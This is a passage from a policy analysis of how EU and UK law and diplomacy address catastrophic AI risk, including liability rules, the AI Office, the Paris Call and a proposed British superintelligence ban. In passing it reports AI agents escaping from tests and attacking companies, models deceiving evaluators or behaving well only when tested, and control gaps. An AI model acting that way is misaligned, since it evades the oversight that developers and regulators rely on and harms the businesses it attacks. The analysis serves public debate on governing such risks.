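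If an escaped agent shut down a hospital's computers, NIS2 would oblige the hospital to report the attack, even if the agent's developer reported nothing. The authorities could then warn other hospitals. But the directive doesn't list AI developers as a sector, so it covers a developer only for another reason, such as running a cloud service. Even then, it regulates the security of the developer's networks, not whether its models try to escape. Together the two laws could make a catastrophic cyberattack less likely to succeed, but they do little about biological weapons or about a model that misuses access its users gave it.

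### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, is separate from the EU. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in September 2024. The treaty binds only those that ratify it, and it takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it.

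States that join the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI must identify and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also consider whether to suspend or ban certain uses. These could include mass surveillance or a government's use of AI to take permanent control of a country. Such a takeover would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. The convention could also give governments a reason to restrict systems that escape human oversight.

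The convention has no court and no fines. Governments must apply it to their own agencies and to companies acting for them, but may choose how to address risks from other companies. It would affect a company like OpenAI only through any national law a government passed to apply it. The convention leaves out national defence, lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, and mostly excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use. These gaps resemble those in the AI Act.

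### Liability when AI causes harm

Liability law makes companies pay for damage, which gives them a reason to prevent it even when no regulator is watching. The revised Product Liability Directive will apply to products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product. People who are injured, or who lose a family member, private property or data, need to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology is so complex that they can't prove the defect or the causal link, a court can presume whichever they can't prove once they show that it is likely.

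The directive has several limits that matter for catastrophic risk. Only individuals can claim, so a company would get nothing if an AI agent wrecked its servers. The directive also doesn't cover damage to property used only for work. A developer can avoid liability if it never put the product on the market or into service, which may protect it when a model escapes from a test. In most countries it can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Researchers still struggle to detect deception in AI models, so developers are likely to use that defence.

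The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, would have helped some of the victims left out. It covered claims based on fault, which companies can bring as well as individuals. Courts could have ordered providers of high-risk systems to hand over evidence. If a claimant proved that a developer had broken a relevant duty of care, the court could also have presumed that the breach caused what the AI did.

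If an escaped agent destroyed a Dutch hosting company's records, the proposed directive would still have required the company to prove that the developer was careless, for instance in how it isolated the test. But the company might not have had to show how that carelessness caused the agent's behaviour, which even the developer may be unable to explain. Without the directive, the company has to rely on Dutch law, and a victim in another country may face different rules of proof.

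In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", and it completed the withdrawal later that year. Technology companies had argued that the new Product Liability Directive was enough. That directive does cover consumers injured by faulty products, but it doesn't cover harm to businesses or discrimination, which the withdrawn proposal could also have covered.

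Some MEPs returned to the subject in 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, demanded that AI companies pay for the damage they cause. The Product Liability Directive already does something close to this for consumers, so her demand would add most if it also covered damage to companies and damage caused by models that escape before release. The Parliament can ask the Commission for a new proposal but cannot force it to write one, and the Commission has spent the past two years trying to reduce the number of digital rules.

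### Possible remedies and the objections to them

The military gap is the hardest to close through EU law, because governments would have to give up powers that the treaties reserve for them. An international agreement on military AI is more realistic, though each country would worry that others were cheating. A defence ministry could also act alone by requiring safety tests in its contracts, which would protect its own forces from unreliable products but do nothing about other countries' systems.

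The Commission could publish guidelines that distinguish scientific research from product development, perhaps using Pistillo's tests of scale and purpose. Universities could object that a limit on scale would burden large projects with no commercial aim. A narrower rule for models that can design dangerous pathogens would not affect most research, but officials would have to keep its technical definition up to date.

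The EU could settle the argument over internal use by adding a sentence to Article 2 that covers models used inside the company, as California's law does. Companies would object that this slows research and exposes trade secrets. Enforcement is a more serious difficulty, because the Commission cannot inspect an office in California without American cooperation. It could instead make sales in Europe conditional on a full account of how the company had used the model before release, including any escapes. Companies that wanted European customers would then have a reason to keep good records from the start. The condition would not affect a model that its developer never intended to sell in the EU.

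Axel Voss's proposal for mandatory testing before sale would stop companies from approving their own models and give the AI Office evidence while they still had a strong reason to cooperate. But the Office's safety unit has about 40 people, and a backlog could keep useful products from Europeans for months. Approval might also falsely reassure people if a model behaved well only during the test. A less demanding reform would require companies to submit the complete Model Report several weeks before release, so that the Office could at least object in time.

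The strictest proposal is a limit on capability, such as CeSIA's red lines or the ban in the British bill on superintelligence. It would stop a company from deciding that a model able to escape was safe enough to sell. But regulators would need a test that developers could not easily game, and the limit would have to cover training as well as sales to prevent an accident inside a laboratory. If only the EU adopted such a limit, it would mostly bind European developers and companies unwilling to lose the European market.

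Stronger liability rules would avoid the need to define a dangerous capability in advance. Critics usually object that uncertain claims would deter investors and favour large companies that can afford lawyers and insurance. Liability has a more basic weakness for catastrophic risk, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. The threat of a lawsuit therefore deters it less once the possible damage exceeds its assets, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue. Compulsory insurance would make insurers examine the risk beforehand, but they have no record of past catastrophes from which to calculate a price.

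## What European leaders have done beyond the AI Act

European leaders have responded to the risk of losing control of AI mostly with speeches, declarations and plans for international bodies, none of which places a legal duty on an AI company. In Britain, which left the EU before the AI Act existed, campaigners have brought a ban on superintelligence before Parliament, but the government opposes it.

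### From the extinction statement to pacing the frontier

Each September the president of the Commission gives a State of the Union speech to the European Parliament and announces plans for the coming year. In the *2023 State of the Union Address*, von der Leyen (2023) read out the experts' statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. She said that AI was moving faster "than even its developers anticipated" and that time to guide it responsibly was running short.

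Most of her remedies were for governments to carry out. She wanted the EU to adopt the AI Act quickly. She also wanted a scientific panel on AI like the IPCC, which assesses climate research for policymakers, and eventually minimum global standards. Until the Act applied, she wanted companies to follow its principles voluntarily. She also planned to give AI start-ups time on Europe's supercomputers.

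The EU signed the Act the following June, and in August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed to set up an international scientific panel on AI. Such a panel can tell governments what the evidence shows but cannot make a company change anything. Governments have still not agreed on the global standards.

In August 2026, Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that the EU counted loss of control over AI among the most serious security risks, The Express Tribune reported. "I wouldn't say I'm afraid of it," she added, but she said companies had to keep assessing their models after release.

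Von der Leyen went further on 16 September, warning that advanced models could enable hacking "on a level we never thought possible" and that models that improve themselves posed a growing danger. Soares and Jahangir report that she told MEPs chief executives were saying it was time to slow down on such models, and that "if the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too". She could also point to AI agents that had escaped from tests that summer, whereas in 2023 she had relied on a one-sentence warning about the future.

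Her main promise was to "invite the main frontier labs for a discussion" on how the EU could support the industry's efforts to pace the frontier (The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026)). The European Commission's summary of the speech, *State of the Union 2026* (2026), adds a promise to keep working with like-minded partners on model evaluation, verification and early warning. It next lists initiatives to spread industrial AI in sectors such as health, transport and defence.

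Von der Leyen gave no date for the meeting and named no companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown*). By early December, no such meeting was publicly known to have taken place.

The offer was in one way more modest than von der Leyen's 2023 plan for governments to set standards. She now proposed to support what companies were already doing. But six weeks earlier, the Commission had gained the power to demand companies' documents, test their models and fine them, so it could get answers from OpenAI without inviting it to a discussion.

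A meeting could still get several rival laboratories to slow down together, as pacing the frontier requires. The AI Act can't do this because it lets the Commission act against only one model at a time. Competing companies that agree to limit technical development risk breaking competition law, and Amodei has asked the US government for an exemption so that the laboratories can coordinate. The Commission enforces the EU's competition rules, which also forbid such agreements unless their benefits justify them and consumers get a fair share of those benefits. It could support pacing without a new law by telling the laboratories in advance what kind of safety agreement it would accept.

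### Reactions to the 2026 speech

Safety groups liked von der Leyen's description of the problem more than her proposed response. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute praised her directness but regretted the absence of red lines and independent evaluation. Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, told Soares and Jahangir that the invitation showed the EU positioning itself to govern the most advanced AI. She warned that frontier expertise builds on itself, so Europe needs enough technical depth of its own even if it never tries to build the largest models. Her warning applies to safety as well as industry, because officials who have never worked closely with such models will struggle to judge what a laboratory tells them about pacing.

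Others objected to the idea's source. Cori Crider, who runs the Future of Tech Institute, disliked that Amodei's phrase had been "copied almost wholesale". In *Wir wollen Künstliche Intelligenz* (We want artificial intelligence), an article for the German digital-rights site netzpolitik.org, Rudl (2026) reports a similar complaint that the companies' apocalyptic forecasts are hard to tell from a publicity campaign, and that democracies need to restrain the companies as well as the technology. Rudl adds that these companies resist regulation and would rather regulate themselves or, as Elon Musk has suggested, check one another.

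This criticism is fair to the way von der Leyen argued. She treated the chief executives' opinion as a reason to share it, which weakens the Commission's case if they change their minds or turn out to have wanted something else. She had better evidence for slowing down that did not depend on Amodei's essay. AI agents had attacked real companies, and the AI Office had already sent questions to more than 30 providers.

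Some in the industry rejected a slowdown altogether. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported Amodei on the day his essay appeared, but on the eve of the speech Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said that competition already gives laboratories a reason to build safely, according to Stanciuc. Competition does give companies a reason to avoid harming their own customers, but much less reason to avoid harming others, such as Hugging Face, which was harmed by OpenAI's model testing. Meta's own model was involved in one of the summer's incidents, so competition had evidently not been enough there either.

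Rudl also noticed that von der Leyen described rivers disappearing in the summer's drought without directly mentioning how much water data centres use. Digital-rights groups have long complained that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from harms people already face, and they could cite the speech as a new example.

### Advice from the Commission's own experts

Two groups of independent advisers gave the Commission a more detailed view of pacing on 16 November. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors issued a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They consider AI exceptional in how fast it develops and how much of life it affects, and think that traditional guard rails no longer suffice. They recommend that the EU:

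- avoid weakening existing laws and enforce the AI Act effectively, even under external pressure;
- update its rules as the technology changes;
- let lower-risk uses advance quickly, but require stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse;
- build the capacity to evaluate AI independently of the companies and of non-European actors;
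- monitor AI continuously, and learn from failures and near misses as well as from serious incidents.

The first recommendation is awkward for the Commission, which had proposed the Digital Omnibus. The advisers warned against compromising legislation less than four months after the delay to the high-risk rules became law. The Commission can answer that it postponed those rules rather than repealed them, but the advisers also asked the EU to maintain its vigilance.

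Amodei wants the most capable models to improve more slowly, while the advisers would set the pace according to how people use AI. A hospital could adopt a scheduling tool quickly, but an agent that controls part of the power grid would have to wait for better tests. This approach is easier to defend politically because it leaves most businesses alone. However, it protects less well against a model that escapes during training, before anyone has put it to use.

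Their concern about actions that are hard to reverse comes closest to the worry about existential risk, which centers on permanent harm. The AI Act has no separate class for models or uses that could cause irreversible harm. The point about near misses is more practical, because the Code of Practice could add a deadline for reporting them without any change to the Act.

The Commission does not have to follow this advice, but campaigners can now quote it. A call for independent evaluation is harder to dismiss as the view of a few worried donors when the Commission's own scientific advisers make it too.

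### Five attempts at international cooperation

In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration created no obligations, and the consensus did not last. At the Paris summit in February 2025, neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed the final statement.

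The attempts of 2026 have mostly involved fewer countries:

| Initiative | Who is behind it | What it commits them to |
|---|---|---|
| International body to oversee AI safety | Finland, Norway and 20 other countries, with EU support | Support for a plan |
| Technology Stability Board | Canada | A proposal, with nothing yet to sign up to |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Six countries and ten companies | Cooperation on testing and alerts, without legal force |
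| Dublin discussion, 13 November | The leaders of the 27 EU countries | Nothing binding; the meeting was informal |
| Call for a safety pact, 1 December | EU ministers | Nothing; they asked for a pact |

Finland, Norway and Canada all want a permanent institution. This is a better aim than another declaration, because an institution's staff keep working after the leaders go home. Its value would depend largely on what those staff are allowed to do. Staff who could only read what companies publish would know little more than a careful journalist. Inspecting laboratories and computing clusters, as nuclear inspectors do power plants, would require the consent of the countries where the laboratories are. Finland and Norway have no leading AI developer that they could open to inspection.

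The name of Canada's proposal resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created in 2009 after the banking crisis. That board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators to look for weaknesses in the whole financial system. Its recommendations are not legally binding, but members press one another to follow them. A similar board for AI could notice that several companies' agents were failing in the same way, though it could not stop a training run.

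Canada may find the EU receptive. In her September speech, von der Leyen proposed making Canada the EU's first associate member and building a technology alliance with it. Supporting such a board would fit that policy, but the open letter from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain shows that in November the groups still thought EU leaders needed persuading.

### What the Paris Call promises

The Paris Call is the only one of the five that companies have signed. The Élysée, the French president's office, published it as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Its signatories agree that rules should be clear and predictable, that evaluation standards should be rigorous, and that they urgently need results on transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. Their first commitment is a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with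 shared technical standards and testing tools.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Since Canada is one of the six countries, at most five of the EU's 27 members signed.

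The companies promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. A company can therefore decide that a test is not appropriate and still claim to honour the text.

The Paris Call adds little to the obligations of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft in Europe, because they had already accepted more precise commitments on testing and incidents when they signed the EU's Code of Practice. It could be more useful for Canada and other countries outside the EU, and for making testing methods consistent. If French, Canadian and American laboratories measure deception in the same way, regulators can compare their results.

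The signatories say their text builds on earlier promises, including the Frontier Safety Commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024. That history is not encouraging, because many leading companies have since retreated from their promises to pause.

### Dublin and the ministers' call

Four days after the Paris Call, EU leaders met in Dublin for their first summit devoted to AI. The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (2026) reports that António Costa, who chairs the European Council, had set three aims in a post on X: competitiveness, AI sovereignty (less dependence on foreign technology) and a contribution to international cooperation on governing AI. Sovereignty had become urgent because the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models for two weeks in June, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI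 at summit next week* (2026).

Two guests, Arthur Mensch and Geoffrey Hinton, briefed the leaders. Mensch heads Mistral, Europe's leading AI developer, which had fought binding rules for models in 2023. Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to invent modern AI, signed the extinction statement and is one of the best-known advocates for AI safety.

The agenda still put competitiveness first (Stanciuc, *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit*, 2026). The EU wants seven "gigafactories", or very large computing centres, but the plan had barely started and governments were arguing over the budget for 2028 to 2034. As she arrived, von der Leyen talked about using data from Europe's manufacturers (B.T., *Von der Leyen vil bruge industridata til at få Europa frem*, 2026). She said the gigafactories would cost about €30 billion and the wider goal of technological sovereignty €500 billion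 or more (Xinhua, *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*, 2026). The war in Ukraine also took up part of the day, because American envoys had just arrived from talks in Moscow.

The Dublin discussion had produced no publicly known new safety measure by early December. It may still have mattered, because the leaders will decide how much money the AI Office gets in the next budget. By von der Leyen's figures, the Office's €46.5 million is about a sixth of one per cent of the cost of the gigafactories.

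On 1 December EU ministers called for a global pact on AI safety after a new warning from Anthropic, and France's minister said that Europe had a strong role to play in shaping worldwide rules. BriefTea's *EU ministers demand global AI safety pact after Anthropic warning*, a brief based on a Politico report, gives no terms for the pact. Ministers can have their officials write a negotiating position, which would make the call more useful than a speech. Anthropic prompted both the call and von der Leyen's speech, and this will not reassure people who think that the company has too much influence over the debate.

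### Why the United States matters so much

The EU has so far failed to win over Donald Trump, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report. Trump said in early November that he did not mind guardrails if they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The two remarks leave some room for a narrow agreement, such as one on sharing warnings about escaped agents, but very little for an international regulator.

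A pact without the United States would leave out the government with the most direct power over OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. An American refusal also gives China an easy reason to stay out. Rudl reports that China's leaders do not want outsiders telling them what to do, and that some people in China describe the American warnings as Cold War tactics.

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres. Von der Leyen said that working with Congress gave the EU a chance to discuss global rules, though it would take time. She was right to be cautious, because the president negotiates treaties and the Senate can only approve them, by a two-thirds majority, or reject them. Congress can pass a domestic law on AI safety, but Trump can veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

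An ordinary American law might do Europeans more good than a treaty. If Congress required AI labs to contain models during testing and report every escape, the rule would apply where most escapes begin. The EU could then focus on exchanging information with American authorities.

Virkkunen says that the EU is also working through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, because incidents like the Hugging Face attack cross borders and will probably happen again. The United States belongs to all three. The G7 and G20 normally proceed by consensus, and the United States and China both have a veto in the UN Security Council. The EU can use these forums to keep the issue under discussion, but not to bypass the United States.

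Cooperation on testing is the part of the programme that does not need American agreement. Europe, Canada and the United Kingdom can agree on methods, share results and warn one another about dangerous models, and most of the companies want to sell in all three places. This would not slow the development of the most advanced models, but it would make it harder for a laboratory to give each government a different account.

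### Britain has testers but no AI Act

The United Kingdom has built technical expertise first and left legislation for later. The government created the AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its researchers test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping with biological weapons, and study how well safeguards work.

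The institute tests models that companies agree to share. It is not a regulator and, unlike the Commission, cannot demand source code, impose a fine or recall a model. A company that disliked its findings could refuse to cooperate next time. Companies still have reasons to take part, because the institute's staff find weaknesses that the companies' own teams miss and a government's interest is good publicity.

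The EU's AI Office has nearly the reverse problem, with strong powers but too few people who can use them. Each side could help the other, as von der Leyen suggested when she named the United Kingdom as a partner in evaluating models. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out its evaluations. If it appointed the institute's staff, they could use their experience with a legal right of access, but the Commission would have to decide how much of a company's secret information a foreign government's employees may see.

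Britain has no general AI law that MPs could amend to deal with catastrophic risk. ControlAI has therefore asked for a separate one.

### Sobel's bill and the letter to Burnham

ControlAI's staff ask members of Parliament for individual meetings, where they explain why they believe superintelligence could cause human extinction and answer questions. Members who are persuaded can then support the campaign publicly, and a few go on to propose amendments or bills. Because the meetings are private, politicians can ask naive questions about AI without looking foolish in front of colleagues.

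On 8 September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill that ControlAI had drafted. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that it would prohibit the "development, deployment and operation" of superintelligent systems. Banning development makes the bill much broader than the AI Act, since a company would break the law by building such a system even if it never sold it. The ban would also apply to Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and is closer to the frontier of AI than any company in the EU. Google could respond by moving the work to California.

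Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an ordinary MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. This is a good way to get attention, but few such bills pass without the government's help, because it controls most of the time in the House of Commons. The bill's second reading, the first full debate on its principles, was due on 13 November, the day of the Dublin summit.

Three days after Sobel's speech, more than 70 MPs and members of the House of Lords wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement. They wanted "a coalition of the willing" against what they called a threat to national and international security. The signatories came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party, among others. Fifteen were former government ministers, and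 one, Robin Butler, was a former head of the civil service.

The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Even a minister who shared the signatories' fears could doubt the bill, because a criminal court or regulator would need to know when a system becomes superintelligent, preferably before it is finished, and no accepted test exists. A ban in one country would also do little about the same research elsewhere. The signatories partly answer this second objection by also asking for a treaty, since a country that has already banned the technology can argue for one more credibly.

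### What the campaign has changed

The campaign has forced the British government to state a position on superintelligence and given supporters from rival parties a text they can defend together, but it has not changed the law. Most politicians had never discussed the subject a few years ago, so this is quick progress for a small organisation.

The letter has less voting power behind it than it appears to. The two Houses have roughly 1,400 members, so the 70 signatories make up about one in twenty. Of the five signatories Stan names individually, only John McDonnell sits in the elected House of Commons. Robin Butler, Zac Goldsmith, Arlene Foster and Floella Benjamin sit in the Lords. They have no constituency to lose and less to fear from party leaders, so it is easier for them to sign, but they cannot bring down a government that ignores them.

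ControlAI's influence is also hard to separate from the effect of the news. Sobel presented his bill on the day Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and a few weeks after AI agents had broken into several companies. ControlAI drafted the bill and published the letter, so neither would have taken the same form without it. But a politician who had found the briefing far-fetched in the spring had better reasons to sign in September. The meetings probably mattered most as preparation, because dozens of legislators already knew whom to call when the incidents happened.

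### Would it work in Brussels?

The briefings themselves would be easy to repeat with MEPs. MEPs are used to meeting advocacy groups, and many have more freedom than British MPs because they do not have to keep a government in office. Several already agree with parts of the case, including Michael McNamara, who signed the call for red lines, and Sergey Lagodinsky, who wants a treaty that includes China.

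The next step is harder, because an MEP cannot introduce a bill. The Parliament can only ask the Commission for one, which takes a majority of all members, or 361 of 720. Fewer than 15 people at ControlAI briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026, or about 19 each. At that rate, about 19 people could brief a majority of the Parliament, if they could handle its many languages and parties. But briefing lawmakers does not guarantee their votes, and in Britain the great majority of legislators have not signed.

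A group with a small staff would do better to wait until a law is open for amendment. It then needs to persuade the few MEPs who negotiate the text, and enough governments in the Council to keep its clause from being removed. ControlAI's plan to open offices in other large countries could help persuade governments, because a German or French minister who wants a ban can raise it in Brussels and at home.

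A ban would still be a difficult request. Von der Leyen supports pacing, but she also wants AI throughout the economy, and her Commission has spent two years loosening digital rules. Requiring developers to report near misses, or the AI Office to test a model before its release, would be a much smaller request and could win votes from MEPs who have never worried about extinction. ControlAI might regard such measures as too small for the danger. If it insisted on a ban and won the 361 votes it needs, the Commission could still refuse to propose one and would only have to give its reasons.
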